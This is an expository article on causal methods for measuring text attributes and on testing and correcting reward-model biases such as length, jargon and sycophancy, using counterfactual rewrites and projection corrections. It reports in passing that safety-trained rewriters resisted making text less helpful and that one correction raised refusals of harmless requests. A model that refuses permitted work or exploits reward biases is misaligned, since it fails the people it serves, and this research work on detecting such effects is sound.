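A gain of 46 points on a 100-point scale just for having served is not believable. With the methods that used a separately trained language model, all 5,291 observations had an estimated probability below 1% or above 99%, so there was practically no overlap. An earlier version of the analysis in Imai and Nakamura's *Causal Representation Learning with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used a slightly different list of military keywords. In that version, Gui and Veitch's method gave −67.8, while Imai and Nakamura's own estimate was +5.5, so theirs changed much less.

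The comparison is good evidence that Gui and Veitch's method can break down on real texts, but weaker evidence that +4.9 is correct, because the true effect is unknown and the people who ran the comparison had developed the winning method. They also counted a biography as military only if it contained "military", "veteran" or "army", so a candidate whose biography mentioned only the navy would count as having no military background.

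All of this depends on what Imai and Nakamura call separability. The other features that affect the outcome must neither determine the attribute nor change because of it. In other words, it must be possible to imagine the same biography with and without military service. This is easy when the biography has a single sentence about the army, but harder when the candidate won a medal, suffered a war injury and went on to run a veterans' charity, because someone has to decide which of these facts belong to the attribute.

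In simulations with 4,000 generated biographies, their method worked well when the attribute was a few military keywords and the confounders were a broad topic and the text's sentiment. When the attribute and the main confounder were two topics with largely the same keywords, every method performed poorly, including theirs.

### Attributes that exist in the reader's perception

These methods treat an attribute as a fact about the text, but readers can disagree about whether an answer is confident or a biography is military. For such cases, Imai and Nakamura propose using the attribute in the text as an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the perception but has no other route to the outcome. The effect of the perception is then

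effect of the text attribute on the outcome / effect of the text attribute on the perception,

with both parts adjusted for the rest of the text. Suppose firmer wording raises an answer's win rate by 6 points and raises the share of raters who find it confident by 30 points. If the wording works only through perceived confidence, the 6 points must come from those 30% of raters, and the effect among them is 6 / 0.30 = 20 points. The result applies only to raters who see the answer as confident when the wording is firm and not otherwise.

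The method also assumes that firmer wording never makes a rater see the answer as less confident, which could be false if some people find "definitely" defensive. The assumption that wording affects the choice only through perceived confidence is harder to accept. Firm wording could also make an answer seem accurate or easy to read, and the calculation would attribute those effects to perceived confidence. Imai and Nakamura acknowledge that an attribute may influence people who don't notice it.

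Measuring the perception is also difficult. Asking raters about confidence before they choose may draw their attention to it, so Imai and Nakamura suggest that researchers could ask afterwards. But then the choice may influence the answer, as it can influence the reasons raters give.

### Can a language model be too good a control?

Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*, argue that more capable language models can more easily encode the attribute itself. They tested this with short political arguments that differed in intellectual humility, meaning that the writer acknowledged uncertainty and considered and respected other views. Their benchmark for the true effect came from their own experiment, in which people rewrote each argument to change its humility.

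To create confounding, they built 100 datasets in which a text's chance of inclusion depended on how respectful readers had found it. They also raised the scores of respectful texts and lowered those of disrespectful ones. A simple method that counted words and used the counts to weight the texts almost always came close to the benchmark, but Gui and Veitch's method and an earlier one by Pryzant and colleagues, both using a small language model called DistilBERT, did not.

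In every dataset, Gui and Veitch's method gave at least one text a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which makes the usual calculation impossible because it involves dividing by zero. Tierney and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had encoded humility. But their example run gives only mixed support for that explanation:

| Outcome | Texts with probabilities of 10% or less, or 90% or more: language model | Word counts |
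|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 33% | 17% |
| Enjoyable to talk to | 29% | 17% |
| Informative | 24% | 17% |
| Well articulated | 21% | 17% |
| Persuasive to others | 17% | 17% |
| Persuasive to the reader | 15% | 17% |

The language model did no worse than word counts on the two persuasiveness outcomes, but its estimates were wrong for those too. They were similar to the unadjusted estimates, and Tierney and colleagues suggest that the model also failed to capture the confounding. It may have kept information about humility but missed respectfulness.

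Respectfulness is also a problematic confounder for this test, because showing respect is part of their definition of humility. A representation that captures humility well will almost inevitably capture some respect, and an edit that makes an argument humbler will often make it more respectful. The benchmark therefore shows that the two language-model methods can fail on realistic texts, but leakage may be only part of the reason. It doesn't show that word counts are generally safer, because a second method that used the same word counts to predict outcomes instead of weighting texts was inaccurate. Without the benchmark, an analyst would not have known which of the two word-count methods to trust.

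### Writers, editors and readers

Tierney and colleagues create the comparison instead of looking for it in existing texts. One group writes texts with or without the attribute, and a second group edits each text to reverse the attribute while keeping everything else. A third group reads and rates texts assigned at random. The analyst then averages the difference in ratings between the humble and non-humble versions of each text. Anything both versions share cancels out, even if nobody has measured it.

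In the experiment, writers produced 343 arguments about gun control, climate change or immigration, and editors wrote at least one new version of each. The final analysis covered 6,195 evaluations of 1,682 texts on five-point scales.

| Outcome | Effect of humility (standard error) |
|---|---|
| Aggressive | −0.57 (0.06) |
| Informative | −0.17 (0.07) |
| Persuasive to the reader | −0.16 (0.07) |
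| Persuasive to others | −0.08 (0.06) |
| Well articulated | −0.01 (0.07) |
| Enjoyable to talk to | +0.03 (0.07) |

Humble arguments seemed less aggressive but also less informative and less persuasive to the reader. The last three effects are indistinguishable from zero.

About half of the original arguments were humble, so editing added humility to some and removed it from others. If editing also made texts slightly clumsier, it would lower the ratings of humble and non-humble versions by similar amounts, and much of that effect would cancel out when the two are compared.

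Making a text humbler can also change other things about it. In one of Tierney and colleagues' examples, the original says, "Guns do not protect people." The humble version says, "I'm no expert, but I don't think that guns protect people." The full edit also lengthened the text from 25 words to 38 and turned a demand to pass gun control "immediately" into a suggestion to pass it "soon". A reader who finds the humble version less persuasive may be reacting to the weaker demand. If humble edits are usually longer and make weaker claims, averaging over hundreds of them will not remove these differences.

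To check the edits, the researchers had readers rate each version's humility from 0 to 100, and removed the 6% of texts in which the rating had moved the wrong way. This check shows that the editors changed humility, but not that they kept everything else the same. Readers could also rate other qualities, such as how strong the claim is, and a computer could count the words.

### What the data can check

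Each method requires the attribute to vary separately from something, and the analyst can check only part of this.

| Method | What the attribute must vary separately from | What the analyst can check | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gui and Veitch | The parts of the text that other things influence | Whether the two predictions give away the attribute | That the predictions capture every confounder |
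| Lin and colleagues | The chosen representation of the rest | Fidelity and overlap | How much the omitted text matters |
| Imai and Nakamura | All other features that affect the outcome | Whether the deconfounder gives away the attribute | That the other features would stay the same if the attribute changed |
| Tierney and colleagues | Everything else that matters to readers, when a person edits the text | Any quality that readers can compare in the two versions | That no unmeasured quality changed |

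The first three methods rely mainly on estimated probabilities to detect poor overlap, and these can mislead in both directions. Values near 0 or 1 may mean that the attribute can't vary separately, or only that the representation has leaked the attribute. In Imai and Nakamura's simulations, Gui and Veitch's method gave a similarly wide spread of probabilities whether or not the attributes were separable, so extreme values did not reliably indicate poor overlap for that method.

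Moderate probabilities may only mean that the representation is crude. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the effect of correctness with helpfulness held fixed, and measures helpfulness by whether an answer is on topic and easy to follow. Many right and wrong answers will get the same helpfulness score, so overlap will look excellent. But an answer that gives the wrong dose is less helpful than the same answer with the right dose. The overlap appears only because the measure of helpfulness leaves out correctness.

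Imai and Nakamura suggest a more direct check. A person or a language model alters only the attribute in the original texts, new readers respond to the altered versions, and the analyst estimates the effect again. If the edits changed nothing else, the new estimate should be close to the original. They note that the main drawback is having to collect new responses. This is easier when the outcome is a reward model's score, because the model can score the altered texts immediately.

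## Rewriting responses to test a reward model

In a paired test of a reward model, a person or a language model rewrites a response to change one attribute, and the researcher compares the scores of the two versions. The researcher then averages the difference over many responses to estimate the attribute's effect. Researchers often call the two versions a counterfactual pair, because each shows what the other would be like with the attribute changed.

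Researchers usually have language models do the rewriting because it is cheap. Reber and colleagues, who developed a method called RATE, paid about $60 to have OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes perfect counterfactual texts as intractable and treats such rewrites as approximations. In that paper, the ideal counterfactual also includes any changes that the altered attribute would cause in other attributes, whereas RATE is meant to hold everything else fixed, which is necessary for a claim about a single attribute.

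### Three estimates of one effect

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much helpfulness raises a reward model's scores, and has a set of responses labelled helpful or unhelpful. The naive estimate is the difference between the two groups' average scores, but this also reflects any other differences between the groups.

The single-rewrite estimate compares each original with one rewrite. Let R(y) be the score of response y, Re(y, 1) a rewrite that makes it helpful and Re(y, 0) a rewrite that makes it unhelpful. The estimate is then

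- R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)) for a helpful original;
- R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y) for an unhelpful original.

Language models tidy up text when they rewrite it. GPT-4o corrected typos, removed stray HTML tags and made the tone slightly more formal, even when instructed to change only the attribute being tested. The original and the rewrite then differ in ways unrelated to helpfulness.

RATE uses a double rewrite. The model rewrites the text once to change the attribute and again to change it back, and the researcher compares the two rewrites:

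- R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) for a helpful original;
- R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) for an unhelpful original.

The calculation no longer uses the original's score. The rewriter produced both remaining texts, so its habits should affect both scores.

The algorithm averages these differences separately over the n₁ helpful originals and the n₀ unhelpful ones. The average treatment effect is the weighted mean of the two results:

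ATE = (n₁ × effect for helpful originals + n₀ × effect for unhelpful originals) / (n₁ + n₀).

The results for each direction are also worth reporting separately, because worsening a good answer might change a reward model's score more than improving a bad one does.

In an invented example, helpfulness adds 2 points to a response's score. An unhelpful original has typos that lower its score by 2 points. When the rewriter makes the response helpful, it also fixes the typos and adds words that raise the score by 0.5 points. When it makes the response unhelpful again, it removes those words.

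| Version | Helpfulness | Typos | Added words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Rewrite | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The single rewrite gives an estimate of 2.5 − (−2) = 4.5, and the double rewrite gives 2.5 − 0 = 2.5. The effect of fixing typos cancels in the double-rewrite estimate because neither rewritten text has typos. That estimate is still half a point too high because the rewriter adds words in one direction and removes them in the other, so their effect does not cancel.

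When the original is helpful, typos push the single-rewrite estimate in the opposite direction. A helpful response with the same typos and no added words scores 2 − 2 = 0. Rewriting it to be unhelpful removes the 2 points for helpfulness but also fixes the typos, which adds 2 points. The score stays at 0, so helpfulness appears to have no effect. The double rewrite still gives 2.5. If half the originals were helpful, the single-rewrite estimates would average 2.25, which is closer to the truth than 2.5, but only because two large errors mostly cancel.

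### What has to be true for the errors to cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. They divide a response's attributes into the one being changed (W), those that rewriting leaves alone, such as topic and language (Z), and those it may alter by accident, such as grammar and word choice (ξ).

The method assumes that the accidental features of a rewrite come from a distribution that depends only on the rewriter, not on whether the instruction was to add the attribute or remove it. GPT-4o's formal tone probably fits this assumption reasonably well, but the added words in the example violate it.

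They also assume that the accidental features add to the reward without interacting with anything else in the response:

R = R₁(prompt, W, Z) + R₂(prompt, ξ).

R₂ then has the same average in both rewrites and cancels in the subtraction, which leaves R₁(prompt, 1, Z) − R₁(prompt, 0, Z), the effect of the attribute alone. If this assumption is false, the estimate applies only to text that resembles the rewriter's. Suppose helpfulness is worth 2 points in tidy text but 1 point in text full of typos. The double rewrite compares two tidy versions, so its estimate is 2 points even when all the originals are full of typos.

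A rewrite can also lose information that the second rewrite cannot restore. One helpful response in the HelpSteer data listed five hit songs with their artists and chart positions. The unhelpful rewrite was one sentence that announced some songs from the 2000s but named none. The second rewrite, meant to be helpful again, was friendlier but still named no songs. ArmoRM, an open reward model, scored the three versions 0.102, 0.059 and 0.068. The estimated effect of helpfulness is 0.043 when the original is compared with the first rewrite and 0.009 when the two rewrites are compared, but the second comparison is between two unhelpful responses.

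The same thing seems to have happened to other responses. The paper's appendix gives scores for another eight randomly chosen HelpSteer responses, seven of them originally helpful. In those seven, the single-rewrite estimates average 0.038 and the double-rewrite estimates average about zero. Seven responses are too few to measure the reward model's preference, but they suggest that the double rewrite can badly understate an effect when a quality is easier to remove than to restore. Reber and colleagues also gave the rewriter only the response, not the user's question, which they acknowledge could be a problem for complex attributes such as helpfulness.

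### Vowels, sentiment and length

Reber and colleagues tested RATE in cases where they had good reason to expect a particular answer. In one test, the attribute was whether a film review started with a vowel, which should hardly affect a reward model's score. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, so a naive comparison would make it look as if starting with a vowel lowered the score.

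One of these reviews began "Imagine that you aer asked by yoru date" and scored 0.064. The rewriter changed the opening to "Picture being asked by your date" and fixed the typos, which raised the score to 0.096. A second rewrite changed the first word back to "Imagine" and scored 0.095. Starting with a vowel lowers this review's score by 0.032 points according to the single rewrite and by 0.001 according to the double rewrite.

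The rewriter did not always follow the instruction. In three of the ten reviews excerpted for this test, one of the rewrites failed to switch the first letter between a vowel and a consonant. For example, "Up until the last 20 minutes" became "Until the last 20 minutes". Such failures do little harm when the true effect is about zero, but they would make a real effect look smaller.

Another test used a sentiment classifier as the reward model. The classifier was accurate, so lengthening a review should not have raised its score. Reber and colleagues built eleven sets of reviews in which the share of long reviews rose from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and fell from 50% to zero among negative ones. As length and sentiment became more correlated, the naive estimate showed a large effect of length, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

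In the last set, all 4,574 positive reviews were long and all 4,574 negative ones were short. The rewriter supplied the missing combinations by shortening positive reviews and lengthening negative ones. The result suggests that changing the length left the sentiment mostly intact, but it can't show whether other attributes changed.

A similar test on HelpSteer progressively increased the correlation between helpfulness and complexity. The naive estimate of helpfulness's effect on ArmoRM's scores rose with the correlation, while both rewrite estimates stayed nearly constant, the double rewrite more so than the single. This shows that the rewrite estimates depend little on which texts are in the dataset, but not that they are correct. In the invented example, the rewriter would add the same words at every level of correlation, so the estimate would stay at 2.5.

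RATE can change conclusions about how length affects a real reward model's scores. For FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, a widely used open model, the naive estimate of the length effect was much larger than RATE's. Reber and colleagues suggest that non-causal correlations in the evaluation data may have led people to overstate the model's length bias.

ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations for non-experts, show how much a second rewrite can change the measured effect of length. With a single rewrite, the longer version scored higher in all eight cases, by 0.019 on average. With a double rewrite, it scored higher in five, and the average difference across all eight was only 0.002. In another example, about why people shake their limbs after stretching, the original scored 0.113, the longer rewrite 0.127 and the shortened version of that rewrite 0.138.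 Length therefore appears beneficial with the single rewrite but harmful with the double rewrite, probably because the rewriter improved the text in other ways.

*One Bias After Another* still found length bias in five high-quality reward models, so these results don't mean that the bias is only a product of naive analysis. The effect may well depend on the reward model and on how the writer changes the length.

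### An instruction changes a bundle

Even a careful writer might have added the words in the invented example, because making an answer more helpful often means adding information. When attributes are entangled in this way, the unwanted changes depend on the direction of the rewrite, so rewriting twice does not remove them.

When attributes are entangled, the double rewrite therefore estimates the combined effect of everything the rewriter adds when asked for more of the attribute and removes when asked for less. What the rewriter changes depends on the instruction. The 2.5 points correctly estimate the effect of this instruction, excluding general tidying, but not the effect of helpfulness at a fixed length.

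Reber and colleagues note that asking for a "more helpful" response is different from asking for one that is more helpful because it provides additional relevant information, and that changing the instruction changes the attribute under study. They consider some ambiguity unavoidable, citing Hernán's argument about vague interventions. In their view, an advantage of rewriting is that researchers can say in ordinary language what they want to change. They recommend reading the rewrites and revising the instruction until only the intended attribute changes.

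That advice came from problems the researchers had with rewriting. When a response was phrased as a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it. Models with safety training tended to avoid making text less helpful. And when the researchers changed the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then changed it back, the final version was about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size".

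Even when an attribute is described narrowly, a rewrite meant to add it can change other qualities too. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to describe specific behaviours that a reward model seems to reward, then tested each description with rewrites. One behaviour was answering the question directly before giving context. For the question "Why can cattle fly?", the lower-scoring response was muddled, saying both that cattle have wings and that they can't naturally fly. The rewriter put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. That edit put an answer first, but it also made the response much clearer.

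The rewriter also removed the behaviour from the higher-scoring response by moving its conclusion to the end, and the score fell from 7.06 to 5.75. The same edit deleted an offer to answer more questions. The order of the answer may affect the score, but these two edits do not show how much.

### Five features and the human majority

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj and colleagues applied the double rewrite to five features that reward models and model judges may overvalue: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) and vagueness. They used 100 queries for each feature. The queries for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated queries that expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy. For vagueness, they used questions about research on language technology.

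GPT-4o answered each query, rewrote the answer to strengthen the feature, then rewrote the result to weaken it. The test compared the two rewrites. The instructions show what each bundle may have contained:

| Feature | Instruction to strengthen it | Instruction to weaken it | What else could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Make it longer and change nothing else | Make it shorter and change nothing else | Amount of detail |
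| Jargon | Use technical terms suited to experts | Use simple words that non-experts understand | Precision, ease of reading |
| Sycophancy | Agree more with the user and mirror their language | Remove agreeable language | Warmth, the position taken |
| Vagueness | Mention more aspects without much detail | Go deeper into the most relevant aspect | Number of aspects covered |

The first instruction for structure was to make the answer more structured and change nothing else. The paper prints the instruction for removing sycophancy in place of the one for removing structure, probably because of a copying error.

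Three people judged each pair, and the researchers took the majority vote. Crowdworkers judged the pairs for four of the features, and the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because these required expertise. Four reward models and three model judges evaluated the same pairs. Overall, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations.

That figure should be compared with how often people disagreed with each other, not with zero. In pairs with a clear majority, about 78% of raters sided with it on average, so individual raters disagreed with the majority about 22% of the time. Each rater's own vote counted toward that majority, so a model that judged just like one more rater would disagree somewhat more often. For length, only about 16% of these pairs had a unanimous vote, compared with the 25% expected if raters had picked one of the two responses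 at random.

The gap between how often reward models and people chose the altered version is easier to interpret. Reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while the human majority chose it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%, so the reward models did not favour jargon overall, but they chose it more than twice as often as people did.

Comparing the models with people is also useful when the rewrites are imperfect. Both read the same pairs, so a difference between their choices still shows that they value something differently. But imperfect rewrites make it harder to identify what that is. People may have rejected the vaguer answers for lacking depth, while the models may have favoured them for covering more topics, and the label "vagueness" would fit both explanations.

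### Checking the rewrites

*VoirDire* (2026), a paper on correcting biases in model judges, divides the effect of a rewrite into parts. In simplified form,

score difference = intended change + accidental change in quality + other unintended changes + noise.

It argues that checks need not eliminate every error, as long as the two unintended parts are small compared with the intended one. Researchers have to measure the unintended parts to judge whether they are small enough.

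To start measuring off-target changes, researchers can use a program to count the words, lists, typos and citations in each version. People or a model judge can compare the versions on qualities such as correctness or clarity, one at a time. If the more helpful version averages 40 words longer, the researcher should report that along with the score difference.

A single grade for the rewrite is less informative. He et al. had two models grade 50 sets of rewrites from 1 to 10 on how well they achieved the edit's purpose with only a small change. In their method, a language model quotes the passages that show the behaviour, and these quotes guide the edits. Its average grades were between 9.2 and 9.6, compared with 8.0 and 8.4 for a plain instruction to remove the behaviour. GPT-5-mini wrote the rewrites and was also one of the two graders, though the other model gave similar grades. A rewrite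 graded 9 could still contain a small unintended change that greatly affects the reward model's score.

He and colleagues also required each behaviour to pass in both directions. Adding it to the lower-scoring response had to raise the score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response had to lower the score. For FsfairX and their best explainer, 65% of behaviours passed when added, 59% when removed and 48% in both directions. The requirement helps detect general polishing, which would tend to raise the score even when the rewriter removes the behaviour. It can't detect the effect of extra words that are added and removed along with the behaviour. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) use a separate term in their model to absorb changes shared by different rewrites, which probably has the same limit.

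Another remedy is to use several rewriters. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) used models from three companies, with instructions to make minimal edits that kept the length and content similar, and avoided attributes that would require major changes. Wang and colleagues reason that a bias is more likely to come from the attribute itself if it appears with all three rewriters. This works well against the quirks of one model, but if all three add words when asked to make a response more helpful, the estimated effect of helpfulness will be inflated in the same way for each.

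Their pairs also differ from RATE's, because a model rewrites the same original in both directions instead of rewriting its own rewrite. In the song example, the helpful version would come from the original list, so it would probably keep the songs. The disadvantage is that when a response already has the attribute, the model may return it almost unchanged, typos included, but thoroughly tidy the other version.

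Some attributes need few of these precautions. Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often gave higher scores to responses with three spaces between words. On one batch of prompts about political opinions, the extra spaces added 0.41 points on average, although a model judge preferred the spaced version only 3% of the time. A simple program can add spaces without changing any words, so anyone can repeat the test with a nearly perfect counterfactual, but nobody can write such a program for helpfulness.

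When attributes are entangled, varying the wording of the instruction is a more useful check than varying the rewriter. A researcher could ask for an answer that is more helpful in general, one that adds the missing information, and one that is easier to follow. If the three estimated effects differ by more than chance would explain, "helpfulness" covers several bundles of attributes with different effects. If they agree, the researcher still has to check that the three sets of rewrites don't share an unintended change.

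Varying the permitted length makes that check more precise. Suppose the instruction in the invented example adds 40 words, and each word is worth the same:

| Instruction | Words added | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Make the answer more helpful | 40 | 2.5 |
| Make it more helpful, adding at most 20 words | 20 | 2.25 |
| Make it more helpful in the same number of words | 0 | 2 |

The trend shows that the words account for half a point, and the last row gives the true effect. Real rewrites would be less orderly. A rewriter that has to add information without adding words must cut something, and the cut may change the score too. For example, in their vagueness instructions, Bharadwaj and colleagues asked the rewriter to make the specific answer about as long as the vague one by going deeper into one aspect. That kept length from giving either version an advantage but probably reduced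 the number of topics the specific answer covered.

A control rewrite avoids the cut. The rewriter adds 40 words of padding to the unhelpful version, which the researcher then compares with the helpful one. In the example, the padded version scores 0.5, so the difference is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. This works only if the padding affects the reward model's score as much as the words that came with the help. If the model penalises repetition, the padded version will score too low and the researcher will overestimate the effect of helpfulness. A researcher could try several kinds of padding and report the range of estimates with the exact instructions.

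## What happens when one bias is removed from a reward model

If paired rewrites show that a reward model overvalues length, its developer will probably want to correct the scores before using them to train another model. Most published corrections target one attribute at a time. Such a correction can go wrong even when the model does overvalue length, because length correlates with other attributes that the model also rewards.

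### Taking an attribute out of the score

The simplest correction is subtraction. A regression estimates how much the score rises with length, and the developer removes that part:

corrected score = score − g × length.

If scores rise by half a point per 100 words, a length correction subtracts two points from a 400-word answer and one from a 200-word answer. Style control adjusts leaderboard scores in much the same way, and it too can remove credit for the useful information in longer answers.

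A developer can also split the score during training. ODIN, a 2024 method, gives a reward model two outputs, one that tracks length and one uncorrelated with it, and discards the length output. But if complete answers tend to be long, an output uncorrelated with length can't give completeness its full value. ALBM, a 2025 variant, keeps the length output and lets its weight depend on the question. *Beyond Reward Hacking*, a 2025 paper on causal reward models, instead adds a training penalty for representing texts differently according to a spurious attribute. Lamparth and colleagues point out that this enforces a condition that is necessary but not sufficient for scores to stay the same if only that attribute changed.

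Another approach works on the numbers that a reward model computes from a text just before it produces a score. *One Bias After Another* averages these numbers over long correct answers and over short correct answers to the same questions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is a direction *p* that roughly represents length. The correction removes the part of each text's numbers *h* that lies along it:

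h′ = h − α(p · h)p.

The strength α is usually 1, which removes that part completely. The developer doesn't need to know how length affects the score, but the direction will also include anything else that differed between the long and short answers.

### Training on edited pairs

Developers can also retrain the reward model on pairs of texts that show it what should and shouldn't matter. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* introduces one such method, Crome. A language model first lists the attributes that should determine quality for a given question, such as factuality and relevance. The paper calls these attributes causal and all others, such as length and formatting, spurious. A language model then improves or worsens one causal attribute of an answer, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

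Crome teaches the reward model to ignore spurious attributes, without the developer having to list them, by attaching two answers to an unrelated question and labeling the pair a tie. A long and a short explanation of vaccines are equally useless to someone asking how to bake bread, so their difference in length shouldn't affect the score.

Crome's causal model assumes that true quality depends only on the question and the causal attributes. An edited pair isolates one causal attribute only under the further assumption that causal attributes don't affect spurious ones. Length violates this assumption, because adding the maximum daily dose to an answer about a medicine makes the answer both more complete and longer. A reward model that learns to prefer the more complete version could therefore be learning to prefer length.

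The Crome paper describes this problem, using the example of length changing with clarity. To address it, Crome reuses the edited pair with an unrelated question and labels it a tie. This may help, but a reward model could satisfy both kinds of training pair by rewarding length only when an answer is on topic. To rule that out, the training data would need pairs of relevant answers that are equally complete but differ in length. The original preference data may contain some, but Crome's edits aren't designed to create them.

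Crome still raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.4%. According to Lamparth and colleagues, a model trained with Crome's scores also had a win rate of 59.9%, compared with 52.4% for one trained with the uncorrected scores, and its answers were about 4% shorter. When Crome was instead used to pick the best of several answers, refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. The results are encouraging for the method as a whole, but they don't show that it separated length from completeness.

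### A correction that passes its own test

Lamparth and colleagues developed a general theory of what single-attribute corrections can do. They start with a list of attributes φ, such as length, confidence and sycophancy, and find the weighted sum of them that best predicts the reward model's scores on some set of texts. The weights are the model's linear reliance on the attributes:

g = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φ × score].

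The standard correction, called a projection, subtracts g_i φ_i from the score, where *i* is the targeted attribute. On the same texts, the corrected score has zero reliance on that attribute and unchanged reliance on all the others, so the correction is certain to pass if the developer checks it on those texts.

The texts used for such checks are the audit data. They may differ greatly from what a model writes after training on the corrected score. Training usually rewards high scores while penalising departures from the starting model. In the ideal case, it changes the probability of each answer to

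new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score / β),

where a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. With β = 1, a one-point advantage in score makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to its rival.

Training therefore increases anything that high-scoring answers have in common, including attributes that don't affect the score. If the starting model's long and short answers differ in confidence, training can also change confidence even when the developer corrects only for length. Length and confidence may be related differently in the audit data, or not at all.

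Lamparth and colleagues compare a model trained on the corrected score with one trained on the original score, and classify the result by what happens to true quality and to the other spurious attributes:

| True quality | Other spurious attributes unchanged | Another spurious attribute changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
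| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

An attribute is spurious in this scheme if it adds no information about true quality once you know the question and the other listed attributes. This definition works only if each attribute can vary while the others stay fixed. Otherwise an attribute could count as spurious just because it never varied on its own. Lamparth and colleagues admit that this condition can easily fail for text. A very short answer, for example, has little room for exclamation marks.

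Length may not be spurious by this definition, because extra length makes some answers better. Correcting for another attribute could then increase length without counting as substitution. Lamparth and colleagues accept that their scheme undercounts failures for this reason.

### Four starting models, one audit

A simplified example shows why audit data can't settle which outcome will occur. Suppose a reward model adds up length, confidence and accuracy, all in standard units, and only accuracy matters. The correction removes length. In the audit data, the three attributes are unrelated. If β = 1 and the attributes of the starting model's answers follow normal distributions, then

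change in confidence = −(correlation of length and confidence),

change in accuracy = −(correlation of length and accuracy).

The table shows the same correction applied to four starting models. It follows an example by Lamparth and colleagues, except that one correlation is reversed so that shorter answers sound more confident.

| Correlation of length and confidence | Correlation of length and accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
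|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every row has the same reward model, correction and audit data, so any test on the audit data gives the same result for every row, even if the tester knows the true quality of each audited answer.

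The impossibility theorem generalises from such a case to show that, in some situations, no measure computed from audit data alone can distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. The proof varies only the starting model, and it needs audit data that differ from the starting model's own answers. If the audit answers come from the starting model and the developer knows β, the developer can reweight them to predict the result of training, although this works badly when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

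Audits can still be useful despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench was informative but far from decisive. Its rank correlation with results was 0.75 when the reward model picked the best of several answers and 0.61 after training.

The word "substitution" can also mislead. In the original version of the example, length and confidence are positively correlated, so confidence falls when the reward for length disappears. This fall also meets the definition of substitution, which covers any change in another spurious attribute. Developers would often welcome less unwarranted confidence, so researchers should report whether the attribute rose or fell.

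Under a companion theorem, three kinds of evidence are enough for a developer to classify the outcome: answers from models, some trained on the original scores and others on the corrected scores; a measure of those answers' true quality; and a complete list of spurious attributes. The theorem also assumes that scores are bounded, that no listed attribute duplicates the others, and that each can vary on its own. It follows almost directly from the definitions, since the outcomes are defined by changes in these quantities. Developers can use it to decide what to measure, although in practice true quality is hard to measure and the list is never complete.

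### A length penalty that cost accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues also tested for substitution in real training runs. They trained Llama 3.2 3B using scores from a leading open reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens in an answer, and ran each version four times with different random seeds.

They measured knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions. For TriviaQA, the model also stated how likely its answer was to be correct.

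| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model became less accurate on trivia and slightly more confident. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, which is good evidence that the penalty was responsible. The size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy under the larger penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

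Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution. They argue that reward models tend to prefer confident wording and that a length penalty discourages hedging, so the model had a stronger incentive to sound sure. They did not test whether the trained model's scores had come to depend more on stated confidence.

The result meets their definition, but the model became more overconfident mainly because it was wrong more often. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without the penalty and by 0.43 with the larger penalty. Of that 0.19 increase, 0.15 came from lower accuracy and 0.04 from higher confidence.

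Shorter answers might be less accurate. The penalty may have taught the model to skip a useful step before answering, or to give answers too short for the grader to accept. Stated confidence could then have risen as a side effect, or for an unrelated reason. The steady MMLU score doesn't rule this out, because a multiple-choice answer needs only a single letter.

The length figures don't help either, because they come from 50 general prompts and not from TriviaQA. Several further tests could separate the explanations:

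- Measure the length of the TriviaQA answers. If the penalised and unpenalised models wrote equally long ones, brevity can't explain the difference.
- Swap the lengths. Have the unpenalised model answer as briefly as the penalised one, and let the penalised model write more. If accuracy follows the length of the answer, brevity is the likely cause.
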